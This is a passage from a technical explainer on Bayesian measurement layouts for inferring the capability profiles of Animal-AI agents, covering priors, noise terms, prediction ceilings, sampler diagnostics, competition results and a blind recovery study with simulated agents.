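This term lets the model attribute an occasional odd result to noise. Without it, one failure on a very easy item could greatly lower a capability estimate, because the model could account for the failure only through low capability.

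Burden and colleagues set the constant to 1 minus the agent's average success. For an agent that passes half its items, this equals the average success, but for one that passes 10 per cent, it means that noise produces a success 90 per cent of the time. The natural choice would be the average success itself, or the success rate of guessing. A noise level of 1 would then mean that the features don't help and the average is the best available forecast.

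This choice changes what the noise level measures. One simulated agent passed items at random, with probability 0.1 whatever the item's features. Its estimated noise level was only 0.11, because the formula then gives 0.11 × 0.9, or about 0.10, with capabilities so low that they contribute almost nothing. A reader who took the noise level for the share of random results would wrongly conclude that this agent was highly predictable from the demands. Another simulated agent, which passed at random half the time, received a noise level of 0.98. These two noise levels are not comparable, so a builder who wants to compare noise levels across agents should use a different constant.

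Each profile element also needs a prior. Burden and colleagues mostly use flat priors, which make every value in a range equally likely before the results come in. The posterior cannot go outside that range. Even with flat priors on the capabilities, some success rates start out more likely than others. In their object permanence model, the capabilities for ramps, platforms and lava each have a flat prior from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. For an item with all three obstacles, the expected success rate before any results is therefore at most 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent.

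The prior for the left-right bias is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts 95 per cent of the probability between about −2 and 2. That is wide when distances run from 0 to 5.3 but narrow when they run from 0 to 56, where two simulated agents with strong side preferences had estimates of 6.3 and −6.3, more than six standard deviations from the prior's mean. Their results were clear enough to override the prior, but a smaller test battery might have left the estimates much too close to zero.

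Prunty and colleagues give each capability a normal prior with mean 3.0 and standard deviation 0.8 on their rating scale, so 95 per cent of the probability lies between about 1.4 and 4.6. The intercept has a much wider normal prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The intercept makes capabilities harder to interpret, because an agent whose capabilities all equal the demands succeeds with probability σ(intercept), which is 0.5 only if the intercept is zero. Raising every capability by 1 and lowering the intercept by 1 would also leave every prediction unchanged, so the results alone cannot determine the general level of an agent's capabilities, and the priors have to do so.

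### The Animal-AI Olympics model, with one item worked out

The Olympics model puts these pieces together in a small space.

| Quantity | Prior or formula |
|---|---|
| Navigation capability | flat from 0 to 5.3 |
| Vision capability | flat from 0 to 1.9 |
| Left-right bias | normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 |
| Noise level | flat from 0 to 1 |
| Navigation performance | σ(navigation − distance × (1 + ½ × behind) + bias × side) |
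| Visual performance | σ(vision − size demand) |
| Predicted success | (1 − noise level) × navigation performance × visual performance + noise level × (1 − average success) |

"Behind" is 0 for a reward in front of the agent, 0.5 for one to the side and 1 for one behind. A reward behind the agent therefore counts as 1.5 times as far away as one in front at the same distance. The size demand runs from 0 for the largest reward to 1.9 for the smallest. In the model, the agent passes each item with the predicted probability.

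Juohmaru, the agent that failed as rewards became smaller and more distant, passed 54 per cent of the items. The estimates are 2.50 for its navigation, 0.92 for its vision and 0.26 for its noise level. Suppose a reward lies directly behind it at distance 3, with a size demand of 0.5.

1. The effective distance is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, so the navigation margin is 2.50 − 4.5 = −2.0, and navigation succeeds with probability 0.12.
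2. The vision margin is 0.92 − 0.5 = 0.42, and vision succeeds with probability 0.60.
3. The product of the two is 0.072.
4. The constant in the noise term is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, so the predicted success is 0.74 × 0.072 + 0.26 × 0.46 = 0.053 + 0.120, or about 0.17.

More than two-thirds of the predicted success comes from the noise term. If the same reward were in front of the agent, the navigation margin would be −0.5 and the prediction would rise to 0.29. These figures use the average estimate of each profile element. Because the estimates are uncertain, a full prediction would repeat the calculation for many plausible profiles and average the results.

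### A ceiling on the predictions

Strangely, the same equations cap the predicted success of the best agents at about 0.87, even on the easiest items. Vision cannot exceed 1.9 and the size demand cannot fall below 0, so the vision margin is at most 1.9 and visual performance is at most σ(1.9), or 0.87. Navigation can only lower the product. For an agent with a high success rate, the noise term lowers it too, because the constant is then close to zero.

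Trrrr, the competition's winner, passed 68 of the 69 items. Even if every item had the maximum predicted chance of success, the expected number of passes would be about 60, and the chance of 68 or more would be less than one in a thousand. The gap between predictions and results is wider on harder items. For the smallest reward, visual performance is at most 0.5. If the most distant reward is behind the agent, its effective distance is 7.95, but the maximum navigation capability is 5.3, so navigation performance is at most 0.07.

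The problem also affects average agents. With Juohmaru's estimates, the predicted chance of success is only 0.61 on the easiest possible item, which has a distance of 0 and the largest reward, and 0.12 on the hardest. This is hard to reconcile with an agent that passed 54 per cent of a varied set of items and did best on the easy ones. Perhaps the code that produced the estimates scaled the margins in a way the printed equations omit. If it did not, the model seriously underestimated its stronger agents, and a forecast from the plain average would beat it for any agent that passes nearly everything.

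This happens because the slope is 1 and the capability range stops at the highest demand. A builder can change either. With a slope of 2.4, the maximum vision margin of 1.9 gives a visual performance of 0.99 on the largest rewards. Keeping the slope at 1 and extending the vision range to 6.5 would allow 0.99 even on the smallest rewards. With that range, the estimate for an agent that passes everything would be high and very uncertain, as it should be when the items don't reach the agent's limit.

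### Dependencies in the object permanence model

In the object permanence model, which has seven capabilities, object permanence depends on memory. Burden and colleagues express this by calculating a memory performance, σ(memory − seconds out of sight), and multiplying the object permanence performance by it. An agent with poor memory will then fail items with hidden rewards even if its object permanence is perfect. Because a failure lowers the estimates of both capabilities, it can be hard to tell from them which one the agent lacks.

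Some demands apply only to some items, so the model must be able to switch them off. For ramps, platforms and lava, performance equals 1 − (1 − capability) × presence, which is 1 when the obstacle is absent and the capability when it is present. The capability here is the agent's success rate with that obstacle, because a feature that is only absent or present has no unit. The presence or absence of a barrier switches the object permanence demand on or off in a similar way.

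The main text defines the demand for object permanence as the time the reward spends out of sight multiplied by the number of other places it could be. The appendix instead multiplies the number of places by 4, the longest time in the battery. For a reward that disappears for one second and could be in 11 other places, the first formula gives a demand of 11 and the second gives 44. The first formula also implies that four seconds with two alternatives are as demanding as one second with eight, which nobody has shown for any agent.

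This model has a ceiling too. The paper gives 4.4 as the upper limit of memory but reports an estimate of 4.8 for the simulated agent that passes everything, so the fitted model must have had a higher limit. The estimate's standard deviation is only 0.01, which suggests that it was very close to that limit. With a memory of 4.8 and a reward out of sight for four seconds, the model gives a memory performance of σ(0.8), or 0.69, although the agent never fails.

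On items held back from the fitting, the model's Brier score for this agent was 0.022, which corresponds to predictions of about 0.85 for an agent that always passes. The ceiling is a more likely explanation than the uninformative prior, which Burden and colleagues blame because no amount of evidence can lead from it to complete certainty. After about 1,700 passes, a flat prior on a single success rate would give a prediction above 0.999.

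A builder can find such problems in a few minutes, before running any agent, by calculating the model's predictions for the easiest and hardest items. The predicted success rate should be close to 1 on both items when every capability is set to its maximum, and roughly the success rate of guessing when every capability is set to its minimum. In the Olympics model with no noise, an agent with no navigation and no vision would pass the easiest imaginable item 25 per cent of the time, because each margin would be zero and each performance 0.5.

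## Fitting the model to one agent and reading its profile

The builder can use the finished formulas in two directions. *Backward inference* goes from an agent's results to the posterior over its profile. *Forward inference* goes from that posterior and the features of a new item to the probability that the agent will pass it. The earlier example with strong and weak skills did both by listing all four possible profiles, but a real layout has too many to list. The Animal-AI Olympics model has four profile elements, so trying 100 values of each would mean 100 million profiles. The object permanence model has nine elements, which would mean 10¹⁸ profiles.

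### Drawing profiles from the posterior

Statistical software avoids this problem by drawing a sample of profiles in which more probable profiles appear more often. The average navigation value in the sample estimates the posterior mean, and the share of sampled profiles with navigation above 3 estimates the probability that the agent's navigation is above 3. Sampling also avoids the rescaling step of Bayes' rule, because a sampler uses only the ratio of two profiles' probabilities, and the rescaling cancels out of that ratio.

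In pseudocode modelled on PyMC, the Python library that Burden and colleagues used, the Olympics model looks roughly like this:

```
with Model():
    # the agent's profile, with priors
    navigation = Uniform(0, 5.3)
    vision     = Uniform(0, 1.9)
    bias       = Normal(0, 1)
    noise      = Uniform(0, 1)

    # linking functions, one value per item
    nav_perf = sigmoid(navigation - distance * (1 + 0.5 * behind) + bias * side)
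    vis_perf = sigmoid(vision - size_demand)
    p = (1 - noise) * nav_perf * vis_perf + noise * (1 - average)

    # backward inference from the passes and failures
    Bernoulli(p, observed = results)
    draws = sample(chains = 2, tune = 1000, draws = 1000)

# forward inference for a new item
prediction = mean of p(new_item) over all draws
```

The `sample` line runs the No-U-Turn Sampler, which Matthew Hoffman and Andrew Gelman published in 2014. It simulates a ball rolling over a landscape in which more probable profiles lie lower. The sampler starts at one profile, pushes the ball in a random direction and calculates its path in small steps from the slope of the ground. It extends the path until the ball begins to turn back, then picks a point on the path as the next draw. A long path can reach a quite different profile that is still plausible, whereas a sampler that makes small random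 changes tends to stay near its starting point. The sampler adjusts its step size during the first 1,000 draws, the tuning phase, and discards them.

The model has to be differentiable because the sampler needs the slope of the results' probability as the capability values change. Under a hard rule such as "the agent passes if its capability exceeds the demand", that probability would be flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so the slope would be zero and give the sampler no direction. The logistic function changes smoothly, so even a badly wrong capability value has a slope that points towards better ones. The results can still be plain passes and failures, because the sampler never has to change them.

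Forward inference should use all the draws, since predictions from the average profile can be overconfident. Suppose three draws give navigation values of 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0, and a new item has an effective distance of 4.5. The chances of successful navigation are 0.03, 0.12 and 0.38, which average 0.18. Using only the average navigation value would give 0.12. Each draw is also a complete profile, so the draws preserve relationships between abilities that a table of averages loses, such as when the results are compatible with either strong navigation and weak vision or the reverse.

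### Checking the sampler

A sampler always returns some numbers, even when it has explored only part of the posterior. Three diagnostics help to detect this.

The first is the number of *divergences*. The ball's total energy should stay constant along its path, and the software reports a divergence when the energy along the calculated path changes too much. This usually happens where the landscape curves too sharply for the step size. Even a few divergences are worth investigating, because the sampler may be missing a whole region of plausible profiles. Smaller steps often fix the problem. If they don't, the builder may have to rewrite the model, for example with a narrower prior. In a measurement layout, the region near a noise level of 1 is worth checking, because the capabilities there hardly affect the predictions and can vary over their whole range.

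*R-hat* compares several chains, which are separate runs of the sampler from different starting points. Vehtari and colleagues (2021) illustrate two ways in which chains can fail: they can settle in different parts of the posterior, or they can keep drifting without settling at all. A single chain stuck in one part can look perfectly healthy, so the check has to compare chains with each other as well as look within them. For long chains, the basic formula is approximately

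R-hat = √(1 + V/W)

where V is the variance of the chains' averages and W is the average variance within a chain. If two chains average 2 and 3 for navigation, and each has a standard deviation of 1, V is 0.5 and R-hat is 1.22. A value close to 1 means that the chains agree.

Even a precise-looking estimate needs this check. *Inspecting posteriors*, a guide to a statistical package, shows an estimate of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.004, from a model whose largest R-hat was 1.76. That R-hat may belong to another quantity in the model, but nobody can rely on the estimate without checking whether it does.

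Running more chains also makes it more likely that a second solution will be noticed. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) describes a PyMC model that infers four abilities of AI systems. Four of its ten runs settled on a different solution from the other six, which shifted some of the forecast dates by months or years. If chains split between two solutions in those proportions, two chains would both settle on the same one 52 per cent of the time, and comparing them would not reveal the other. With four chains, this would happen about 16 per cent of the time.

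Successive draws resemble each other, so 2,000 draws may contain only as much information as 500 independent ones, in which case the *effective sample size* is 500. The sampling error of a posterior mean is the posterior standard deviation divided by the square root of the effective sample size, so an effective sample size of 400 makes the error one-twentieth of the standard deviation. Biogeme is a package for modelling choices, and its guidance is that about 400 is generally enough for the centre of the posterior and about 100 for its tails, with R-hat typically at most 1.01.

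Bob Carpenter (2026), in *The high cost of split R-hat*, describes his hope that a low enough R-hat threshold would guarantee a large enough effective sample size. With two chains, an R-hat of 1.01 corresponds to an effective sample size of only about 100. Reaching 400 would take an R-hat of about 1.0025, so it is simpler to check both numbers. Carpenter also questions the common practice of splitting each chain in half before calculating R-hat to catch chains that drift together. He knows of no case in which the No-U-Turn Sampler needed the split.

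None of these diagnostics tests whether the model is right. A sampler can explore the posterior of a badly wrong model very thoroughly.

### Results for the 68 competitors

Burden and colleagues fitted the Olympics model separately to each of the 68 agents from the competition Crosby and colleagues held at the 2019 NeurIPS conference. They used 23 tasks in three variants each, giving 69 items that simple goal-directed behaviour could solve. Each fit had two chains of 1,000 draws after tuning. The 2023 version of their paper does not give R-hat or effective sample sizes with its description of the sampling.

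The results table does allow an indirect check on the sampling error, however. Eleven agents each passed 26 per cent of the items and have almost the same estimates, so they probably passed the same items. If they did, the differences between their estimates come only from the sampler. Their bias estimates differ by at most about 0.06, while the posterior standard deviation is around 0.7. The sampling error therefore seems small, at least for these agents, and running the sampler for longer would not make their posteriors narrower.

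The table below compares four of the agents with the prior, which is the model's estimate before it is fitted to any results. Each entry is a mean plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Profile element | Prior | Juohmaru | Sparklemotion | Thursday | MadStorks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 2.65 ± 1.53 | 2.50 ± 1.08 | 0.40 ± 0.38 | 0.71 ± 0.50 | 0.39 ± 0.33 |
| Vision | 0.95 ± 0.55 | 0.92 ± 0.44 | 0.59 ± 0.45 | 0.34 ± 0.29 | 0.32 ± 0.27 |
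| Left-right bias | 0 ± 1 | 0.14 ± 0.85 | 0.01 ± 0.81 | 1.14 ± 0.76 | 0.19 ± 0.79 |
| Noise level | 0.50 ± 0.29 | 0.26 ± 0.17 | 0.31 ± 0.13 | 0.06 ± 0.06 | 0.08 ± 0.06 |
| Items passed | | 54% | 36% | 30% | 28% |

Burden and colleagues see the same contrast in the profiles as in the two agents' grids, pointing to Sparklemotion's lower capabilities and higher noise level. The estimates only partly support this. Because the two fits are separate, the variance of a difference between the agents is the sum of their variances. If the posteriors are roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 97 per cent probability that Juohmaru's navigation is better, but only about a 70 per cent probability that its vision is better and about a 60 per cent probability that Sparklemotion has the higher noise level.

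Juohmaru's vision estimate is also very close to the prior. The 69 results moved the mean from 0.95 to 0.92 and the standard deviation from 0.55 to 0.44. A reader who saw only "0.92 ± 0.44" might take it for a measurement of mediocre vision, when it mostly reflects the middle of the range the builders chose. Printing the prior beside each estimate prevents this mistake.

Sparklemotion's navigation estimate did move far from the prior, but it is harder to interpret. Taken literally, a value of 0.40 means the agent has an even chance of reaching a reward almost next to it, yet it passed 36 per cent of the items. The noise term accounts for many of these passes, since it adds 0.31 × 0.64, or about 0.20, to the predicted success on every item. The low navigation value therefore mainly indicates that nearness helped this agent less than it should help a competent navigator. An agent with a low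 value may still reach some distant rewards.

The profile also shows no sign of Sparklemotion's side preference, which Burnell and colleagues had found in a larger set of 99 items. The estimate is 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.81, so a strong preference in either direction is still possible.

### Thursday and MadStorks

Thursday and MadStorks passed about the same share of the items. Burden and colleagues explain this by saying that Thursday navigates much better but loses the advantage through a stronger tendency to go right, even when the reward is on the left. The posteriors are too wide to support such a specific explanation. The probability is about 70 per cent that Thursday is the better navigator and about 81 per cent that it has the stronger rightward bias. The probability that Thursday has a rightward bias at all, regardless of how it compares with MadStorks, is about 93 per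 cent. This suggests a real bias, but Thursday's is the largest in a table of 68 agents, so some of its size may be due to chance.

A further difficulty is that, under the printed formula, Thursday's bias can improve its performance. At an effective distance of 3, its navigation of 0.71 would give it a 9 per cent chance of reaching a reward if it had no bias. Its estimated bias raises this to 24 per cent on the right and lowers it to 3 per cent on the left, which averages about 14 per cent if rewards are equally common on both sides. The average rises whenever the margin is well below zero, because the probability has more room to rise than to fall. A rightward bias would explain a poor score only if most rewards were on the left or most items were easy for the agent.

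A different pair better supports the idea that agents with similar scores can have different profiles. Qodiak and INAOE1 both passed roughly 70 per cent of the items, but their navigation estimates are 4.15 and 2.44, with standard deviations of about 0.7 and 0.6. The probability that Qodiak is the better navigator is about 96 per cent. Choosing the pair after seeing the whole table makes this figure somewhat too high, but the difference would be worth testing with new items.

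Several statements in the text of the 2023 version disagree with its own table.

| Agent and estimate | Text | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, bias | 1.14 in the main text, 0.73 in the appendix | 1.14 |
| MadStorks, bias | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| Octopus, bias | "strong" | −0.08 |
| daydayup, vision | 0.92 ± 0.44 | 0.74 ± 0.46 |
| y.yang, navigation | 3.82 ± 0.45 | 3.82 ± 0.85 |

The text's vision figures for daydayup are identical to Juohmaru's, so they were probably copied by mistake. The y.yang discrepancy matters more, because the text makes the estimate look almost twice as precise as the table does.

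### Narrow estimates at the edge of the range

A narrow posterior can also mislead. Trrrr, the winner, has a vision estimate of 1.85 ± 0.08, which looks over five times as precise as Juohmaru's. But Trrrr's near-perfect results push the estimate against the prior's upper limit of 1.9, and they would fit a vision of 3 or 6 at least as well, so its vision is best read as at or beyond the top of the range the items cover.

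The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale. Sparklemotion's navigation capability cannot be negative, so its posterior must be lopsided, with most of the probability near zero and a long tail above. The summary "0.40 ± 0.38" does not show this shape. An interval containing 95 per cent of the posterior draws would show it, and a histogram would show it better.

### Predicting the items left out

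Burden and colleagues also tested forward inference on unseen items. They set aside a random 20 per cent of the 69 items, or about 14, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the results on the items set aside. With so few items, one split could easily make the model look better or worse than it is, so they repeated the procedure 15 times and averaged each agent's Brier scores. That makes 1,020 fits for the 68 agents, which the free version of Google Colaboratory could handle. Anyone who repeats the test should calculate the average in the noise term from only the items used for fitting, because otherwise information about the held-out results leaks into the predictions.

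The model predicted success better than the agent's average success rate did for agents that passed between 20 and 70 per cent of the items. The table lists 33 of the 68 agents in this range, including the eleven that look like duplicates, so the evidence covers perhaps 23 distinct patterns of behaviour. Outside this range, there is less room to improve on the average. For an agent that passes 90 per cent of the items, always predicting 0.9 gives an expected Brier score of 0.09. The printed model also cannot produce high enough predictions for the strongest agents.

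The wide posteriors are compatible with the held-out test result. A model can predict fairly well without identifying whether vision or navigation caused the failures, as long as both explanations lead to similar predictions for the held-out items.

### What to do about a wide posterior

The builder first checks whether the width matters for the intended use. If an agent's navigation capability is estimated at 4.8 ± 0.4, its limit is uncertain, but at a distance of 1 it succeeds with a probability of 0.97 if the true value is 4.4 and 0.99 if it is 5.2. Someone who needs the agent only at short range doesn't need a narrower estimate. The builder can check any planned use by running forward inference on typical items and seeing how much the predictions vary between draws.

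If the uncertainty matters, it usually helps most to test the agent on more items near its limit. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* gives the same advice for population models, and Burden and colleagues suggest choosing items for Juohmaru by difficulty instead of using every item. Keeping the items' other demands low makes a large difference. For Juohmaru, an item at its navigation limit with the largest reward provides about three and a half times as much information about navigation as the same item with the smallest reward, ignoring noise. With the smallest reward, most failures could be due to poor vision.

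The builder can estimate in advance how many items are needed. Halving the uncertainty about Juohmaru's navigation, from 1.08 to about 0.5, would take roughly 23 ideally placed items without noise, and more than 40 at the agent's estimated noise level of 0.26. Both figures assume that the builder already knows the agent's vision and exactly where its navigation limit lies, so the real number would be higher. It makes sense to add items in batches, refit the model after each one, and place the next batch closer to the new estimate.

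More items help much less when the model lacks a feature that affects the results. Burden and colleagues regard persistently wide posteriors as a sign of either too few items or a missing capability or bias. To tell which, the builder can subtract the predicted probability from each result and group the differences by features that the model does not use. If the agent keeps failing items with green walls that the model predicts it will pass, wall colour should be added to the model. The model can also lack a combination of existing features. For example, the Olympics model uses a reward's actual size as the demand on vision, but its apparent size, which also depends on distance, might be a better demand.

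A missing feature does not always widen the posterior. 41Animals passed 87 per cent of the items and has a noise level of only 0.05, but its capabilities do not explain why its failures form a diagonal band in the grid of distance and size. Burden and colleagues suggest that a left-right bias may account for the band. The estimated bias is 0.45 ± 0.91, which leaves a 31 per cent chance that the agent prefers the other side, so the band remains unexplained. Builders should therefore compare predictions with results even when the estimates are narrow.

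When the builder cannot add new items, as with an old competition, they can simplify the model instead. The left-right bias is an obvious candidate for removal, since its standard deviation stayed above 0.6 for every agent, compared with 1 in the prior. Removing it would probably narrow the other estimates a little, but it would also assume that no agent has a side preference, which would be wrong for some of them. Another option is to merge navigation and vision into a single capability for fetching rewards. The builder could estimate this capability more precisely from the results, but could no longer tell from it why the agent failed.

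Burden and colleagues recommend fitting the model in stages when the battery allows it. The posterior from items that depend mainly on one capability can serve as the prior for items that combine several, which leaves fewer plausible explanations for the agent's results on those later items.

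## Testing the method on agents whose abilities are known

The estimate of 0.71 for Thursday's navigation ability comes from the agent's passes and failures, and there is no independent measurement to compare it with. Looking inside the agent rarely helps, because none of the many weights in its neural network is labelled as a navigation limit. Held-out items test the predictions, but two different profiles can lead to nearly the same predictions. To test the profile itself, researchers need agents whose abilities were set in advance.

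Burden and colleagues tested their method on simulated results, in what is called a *recovery study*. They could handicap a strong agent, for example by blurring its view, but they thought it would be extremely difficult to build a varied set of real agents with chosen levels of each ability. Prunty and colleagues later ran a recovery study with 20 simulated agents for their model of language tasks.

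### A blind test with 30 simulated agents

Burden and colleagues split into two teams, here called the designers and the modellers. The designers invented 30 agents, each of which was a rule giving the probability of passing any item in the object permanence battery. They used the rules to generate a pass or a failure for every item, so no agent ever moved through an arena. The modellers wrote the measurement layout, fitted it to each agent's results and described the agent without seeing the rules, so they could not tailor the layout to the agents. If they had known that one agent failed at green barriers, for example, they could have added barrier colour to the layout.

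| Type of agent | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 | Agent 5 passes every item with probability 0.9 |
| Single weakness | 11 | Agent 6 has object permanence and passes with probability 0.95, but only 0.1 if there is lava |
| Context-specific | 12 | Agent 23 passes all basic and cup items and fails the rest |
| Imitator | 2 | Agent 15 goes to where it last saw the reward |

The context-specific agents can handle one or two of the three task types. Each of the six possible combinations has a strict version, which always passes the types it can handle and always fails the others, and a noisier version, which passes them with probability 0.75 and 0.1 respectively.

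The published item counts add up to 2,780, but the paper reports 2,188 items. The chick task may have had 603 controls instead of the reported 1,195. That would bring the total to 2,188, and the pass rates calculated for the six strict agents would match the reported ones to within about one percentage point. The match implies that these agents fail the controls of the task types they cannot do, even though the reward is in plain sight.

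Agent 7's results do not fit its design. It is supposed to fail most items that have lava or a very red barrier, so it should pass no more often than Agent 6, which has trouble only with lava. But Agent 7 passed 85 per cent of the items, while Agent 6 passed 53 per cent. Perhaps the code made Agent 7 fail only when lava and a red barrier occurred together. Anyone running a recovery study should compare the simulated results with the design before fitting the model.

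### How the model represents object permanence

For an item with a hidden reward, the 2023 version of the model calculates

object permanence performance = σ(memory − seconds out of sight) × σ(object permanence − 4 × other places)

where "other places" is the number of alternative places the reward could be. Three cups leave two other places, so a cup item has an object permanence demand of 8. Grid items with 4, 8 and 12 holes have demands of 12, 28 and 44. The model then multiplies this performance by the ones for vision, distance, ramps, platforms and lava.

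The printed formula is longer because it includes a switch for the barrier, which is 1 if a barrier hides the reward and 0 otherwise:

memory performance × σ(48.4 − (48.4 − (object permanence − 4 × other places)) × barrier)

With a barrier, the two 48.4s cancel and leave the ordinary margin. Without one, the second factor is σ(48.4), which is practically 1. The inner "48.4 −" is easy to drop when copying the formula, and predicted success would then fall as object permanence rises. A builder can catch this mistake by comparing the predictions for one low and one high capability value.

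The switch does not turn off memory, although the main text says object permanence performance is 1 when there is no barrier. Under the printed formula, an agent with zero memory would fail at least half the items in which the reward never disappears, because σ(0) is 0.5.

Multiplying by memory also makes memory and object permanence hard to separate. Suppose a reward is out of sight for two seconds and could be in two other places. An agent with a memory of 1 and excellent object permanence passes this part of the item with probability 0.27, while one with a memory of 5 and an object permanence of 7 passes with probability 0.26. To tell these agents apart, the battery needs some items in which the reward disappears briefly among many places and others in which it disappears for a long time among few.

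The model printed in the paper differs slightly from the one Burden and colleagues fitted. The printed prior for navigation on flat ground is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, yet many agents have estimates of 56. The printed limit for object permanence is 48.4, yet there are estimates of 50. Burden and colleagues planned to release their code when the paper was published, and it would be a better basis for repeating the study than the printed model.

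### Weaknesses found and missed

Burden and colleagues report that the model led to a correct description in around 75 per cent of cases. The figure is approximate because they compared the agents' designs with the modellers' descriptions on a colour scale from green to red. It also depends on the mix of agents, and more imitators would have lowered it.

The modellers recognised all five reference agents and most of the single weaknesses. Agent 6, designed with a lava capability of 0.1, has an estimated value of 0.08. Agent 9, designed with a ramp capability of 0.1, has an estimated value of 0.14. Both agents' other capabilities are near the top of their ranges.

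Some errors came from how the modellers interpreted the estimates. The estimated left-right bias was −0.25 ± 0.24 for Agent 5 and −0.24 ± 0.23 for Agent 16. The modellers described the first as a slight right bias and the second as a slight left bias. Both agents were designed without a side preference, and both estimates are only about one standard deviation from zero. The modellers also reported slight right biases for Agents 9 and 11 alongside their real weaknesses. This contradicts the paper's statement that the model does not infer a nonexistent weakness alongside a real one. A rule fixed in advance, such as reporting a bias only if the 95 per cent interval excludes zero, would have prevented most of these mistakes.

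Agent 17 shows that a narrow posterior can also be wrong. It has object permanence but a poor memory, so it struggles when the reward stays hidden for longer. The model's estimates reflected the poor memory but also put object permanence at 28 ± 0.4, far below the perfect agent's 50. A grid item with eight holes has a demand of 28, so the estimate implies that the agent often loses track of a reward among that many holes, a limit it was not designed to have. Burden and colleagues attribute the error to the way object permanence depends on memory in the model.

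The sampler may have failed for two context-specific agents, Agents 21 and 26, whose object permanence estimates are 25 ± 23 and 27 ± 22. A uniform distribution from 0 to about 53 would have a standard deviation of only about 15, so a standard deviation of 23 means that most of the probability lies near the two ends. For example, one chain near 2 and another near 48 would produce 25 ± 23. The average would then describe neither chain, and checking R-hat would have revealed the problem.

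### Errors for each capability

For the second comparison with the designs, Burden and colleagues rescaled every capability to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value. They calculated this error for all 30 agents and separately for the 13 whose designs used only features in the model. The errors for the other 17 can be calculated from those two figures.

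| Capability | All 30 agents | 13 with only modelled features | Other 17 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Navigation on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 | below 0.08 |
| Lava | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

An error of 0.13 for object permanence corresponds to about one and a half hiding places, and 0.35 to about four. That is a large difference when the tasks in the battery have between one and eleven hiding places. Guessing 0.5 for every agent would give an error of 0.29 if the true values were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Leaving out features that mattered to the agents therefore ruined the estimates of object permanence, platforms and ramps.

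The error for vision shows the opposite pattern, with nearly all of it coming from the 13 agents that the model should have handled well. Agents 3 and 4, which passed only 10 and 3 per cent of the items, are the most likely source. Their vision estimates are 2.9 and 4.0 on a scale that ends at 6. When other parts of the model already account for nearly all of an agent's failures, its results provide little evidence about its vision, and the estimate stays near the middle of the prior.

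The agents' true capabilities are partly a matter of judgement, because the designers specified probabilities of passing rather than capabilities in seconds or units of distance. Agent 5, for example, passes every item with probability 0.9, which doesn't correspond to any particular memory span. A recovery study avoids this problem by simulating results from the layout's own formulas, using exact values for every capability. But it tests only whether the fitting works, because the simulated agents always behave as the model assumes. A builder should do both tests, starting with the recovery study, which is easier.

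### Predictions for unseen items

The modellers also fitted the layout to 80 per cent of each agent's results and used it to predict the rest. Its predictions had a lower (better) Brier score than predictions based on the agent's average success rate for 21 of the 30 agents, the same score for four and a higher one for five. The mean score was 0.127 for the layout and 0.178 for the averages.

A simulated agent's design gives its exact probability of passing each item, which is not available for real agents. No forecast can do better on average than one that uses these probabilities. The last column of the table gives the expected score of that forecast.

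| Agent | Design | Average success rate | Model | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | usually fails with lava | 0.250 | 0.067 | 0.07 |
| 9 | usually fails with ramps | 0.240 | 0.060 | 0.06 |
| 23 | passes only basic and cup items | 0.250 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 12 | does better with rewards on the right | 0.235 | 0.218 | about 0.17 |
| 8 | usually fails with very green barriers | 0.103 | 0.109 | 0.05 |
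| 5 | passes everything with probability 0.9 | 0.089 | 0.099 | 0.09 |
| 15 | goes to where it last saw the reward | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0 |

For Agents 6 and 9, the model predicted as well as possible. For Agent 5, the average is the best possible forecast, and the model did worse than that, probably because of the same ceiling that affected its predictions for the perfect agent.

The model lacks the only feature that matters for Agent 8, which is how green the barriers are. The agent passes 10 per cent of items with very green barriers and 95 per cent of the rest, for an average of 88 per cent. The model could not separate the two groups, so its predictions were slightly worse than using the average for every item. It also inferred a slight weakness with lava, at 0.93 ± 0.02. Burden and colleagues suggest that this came from chance in the simulated results. Green barriers may instead have been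 a little more common in arenas with lava, which the builder could check by counting.

### Good predictions with the wrong explanation

The model's predictions for Agent 23 have one of the best Brier scores in the study, but the profile it inferred is among the most misleading. The model does not include task type, so it attributed the agent's failures to platforms. Among the items that require object permanence, only the cup items have no platforms. This attribution predicted the agent's results almost perfectly because the held-out items came from the same battery, where platforms were just as good a stand-in for task type.

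A cup item with a platform would expose the error, because the model would predict almost certain failure and the agent would pass, making the squared error close to 1. On a grid item without a platform, the model would probably make the opposite mistake. Held-out items can reveal a wrong explanation only if some of them combine features in ways that lead the rival explanations to predict different results.

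Burden and colleagues write that the failures also counted, in the model, as evidence that Agent 23 lacks object permanence. The estimate of 33 ± 11 gives little support for this claim. If platforms explained all the failures, the results would show only that object permanence is high enough for the cup items. Any value from about 12 to the top of the range would then be roughly equally plausible, which would give a mean of about 33 and a standard deviation of about 12. So the 33, like Juohmaru's vision estimate, is not a measurement of mediocre ability.

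Agent 23's design makes the case harder, because the agent also fails the grid and chick controls, where the reward stays visible. A lack of object permanence could not explain those failures. The agent is better described as one that succeeds only in certain arenas. An agent that better simulated context-specific object permanence would pass all the controls and fail only when the reward is hidden in some task types.

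The reverse error can also occur. For Agent 12, the model correctly found a strong rightward bias (estimated at 6.3), yet its predictions achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement over the average. The agent's navigation estimate is 52. With the bias included, a reward 20 units away has a margin of 38 on the right and 26 on the left, so the model predicts almost certain navigation on both sides. The side affects the prediction only when the reward is more than about 40 units away. But the agent was designed to pass with probability 0.95 on the right, 0.6 in the centre and 0.3 on the left at every distance. The model attributed most of this variation to noise (estimated at 0.35). A separate factor for the side of the reward, multiplied with the others, would have fitted the agent much better.

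### Strategies that imitate object permanence

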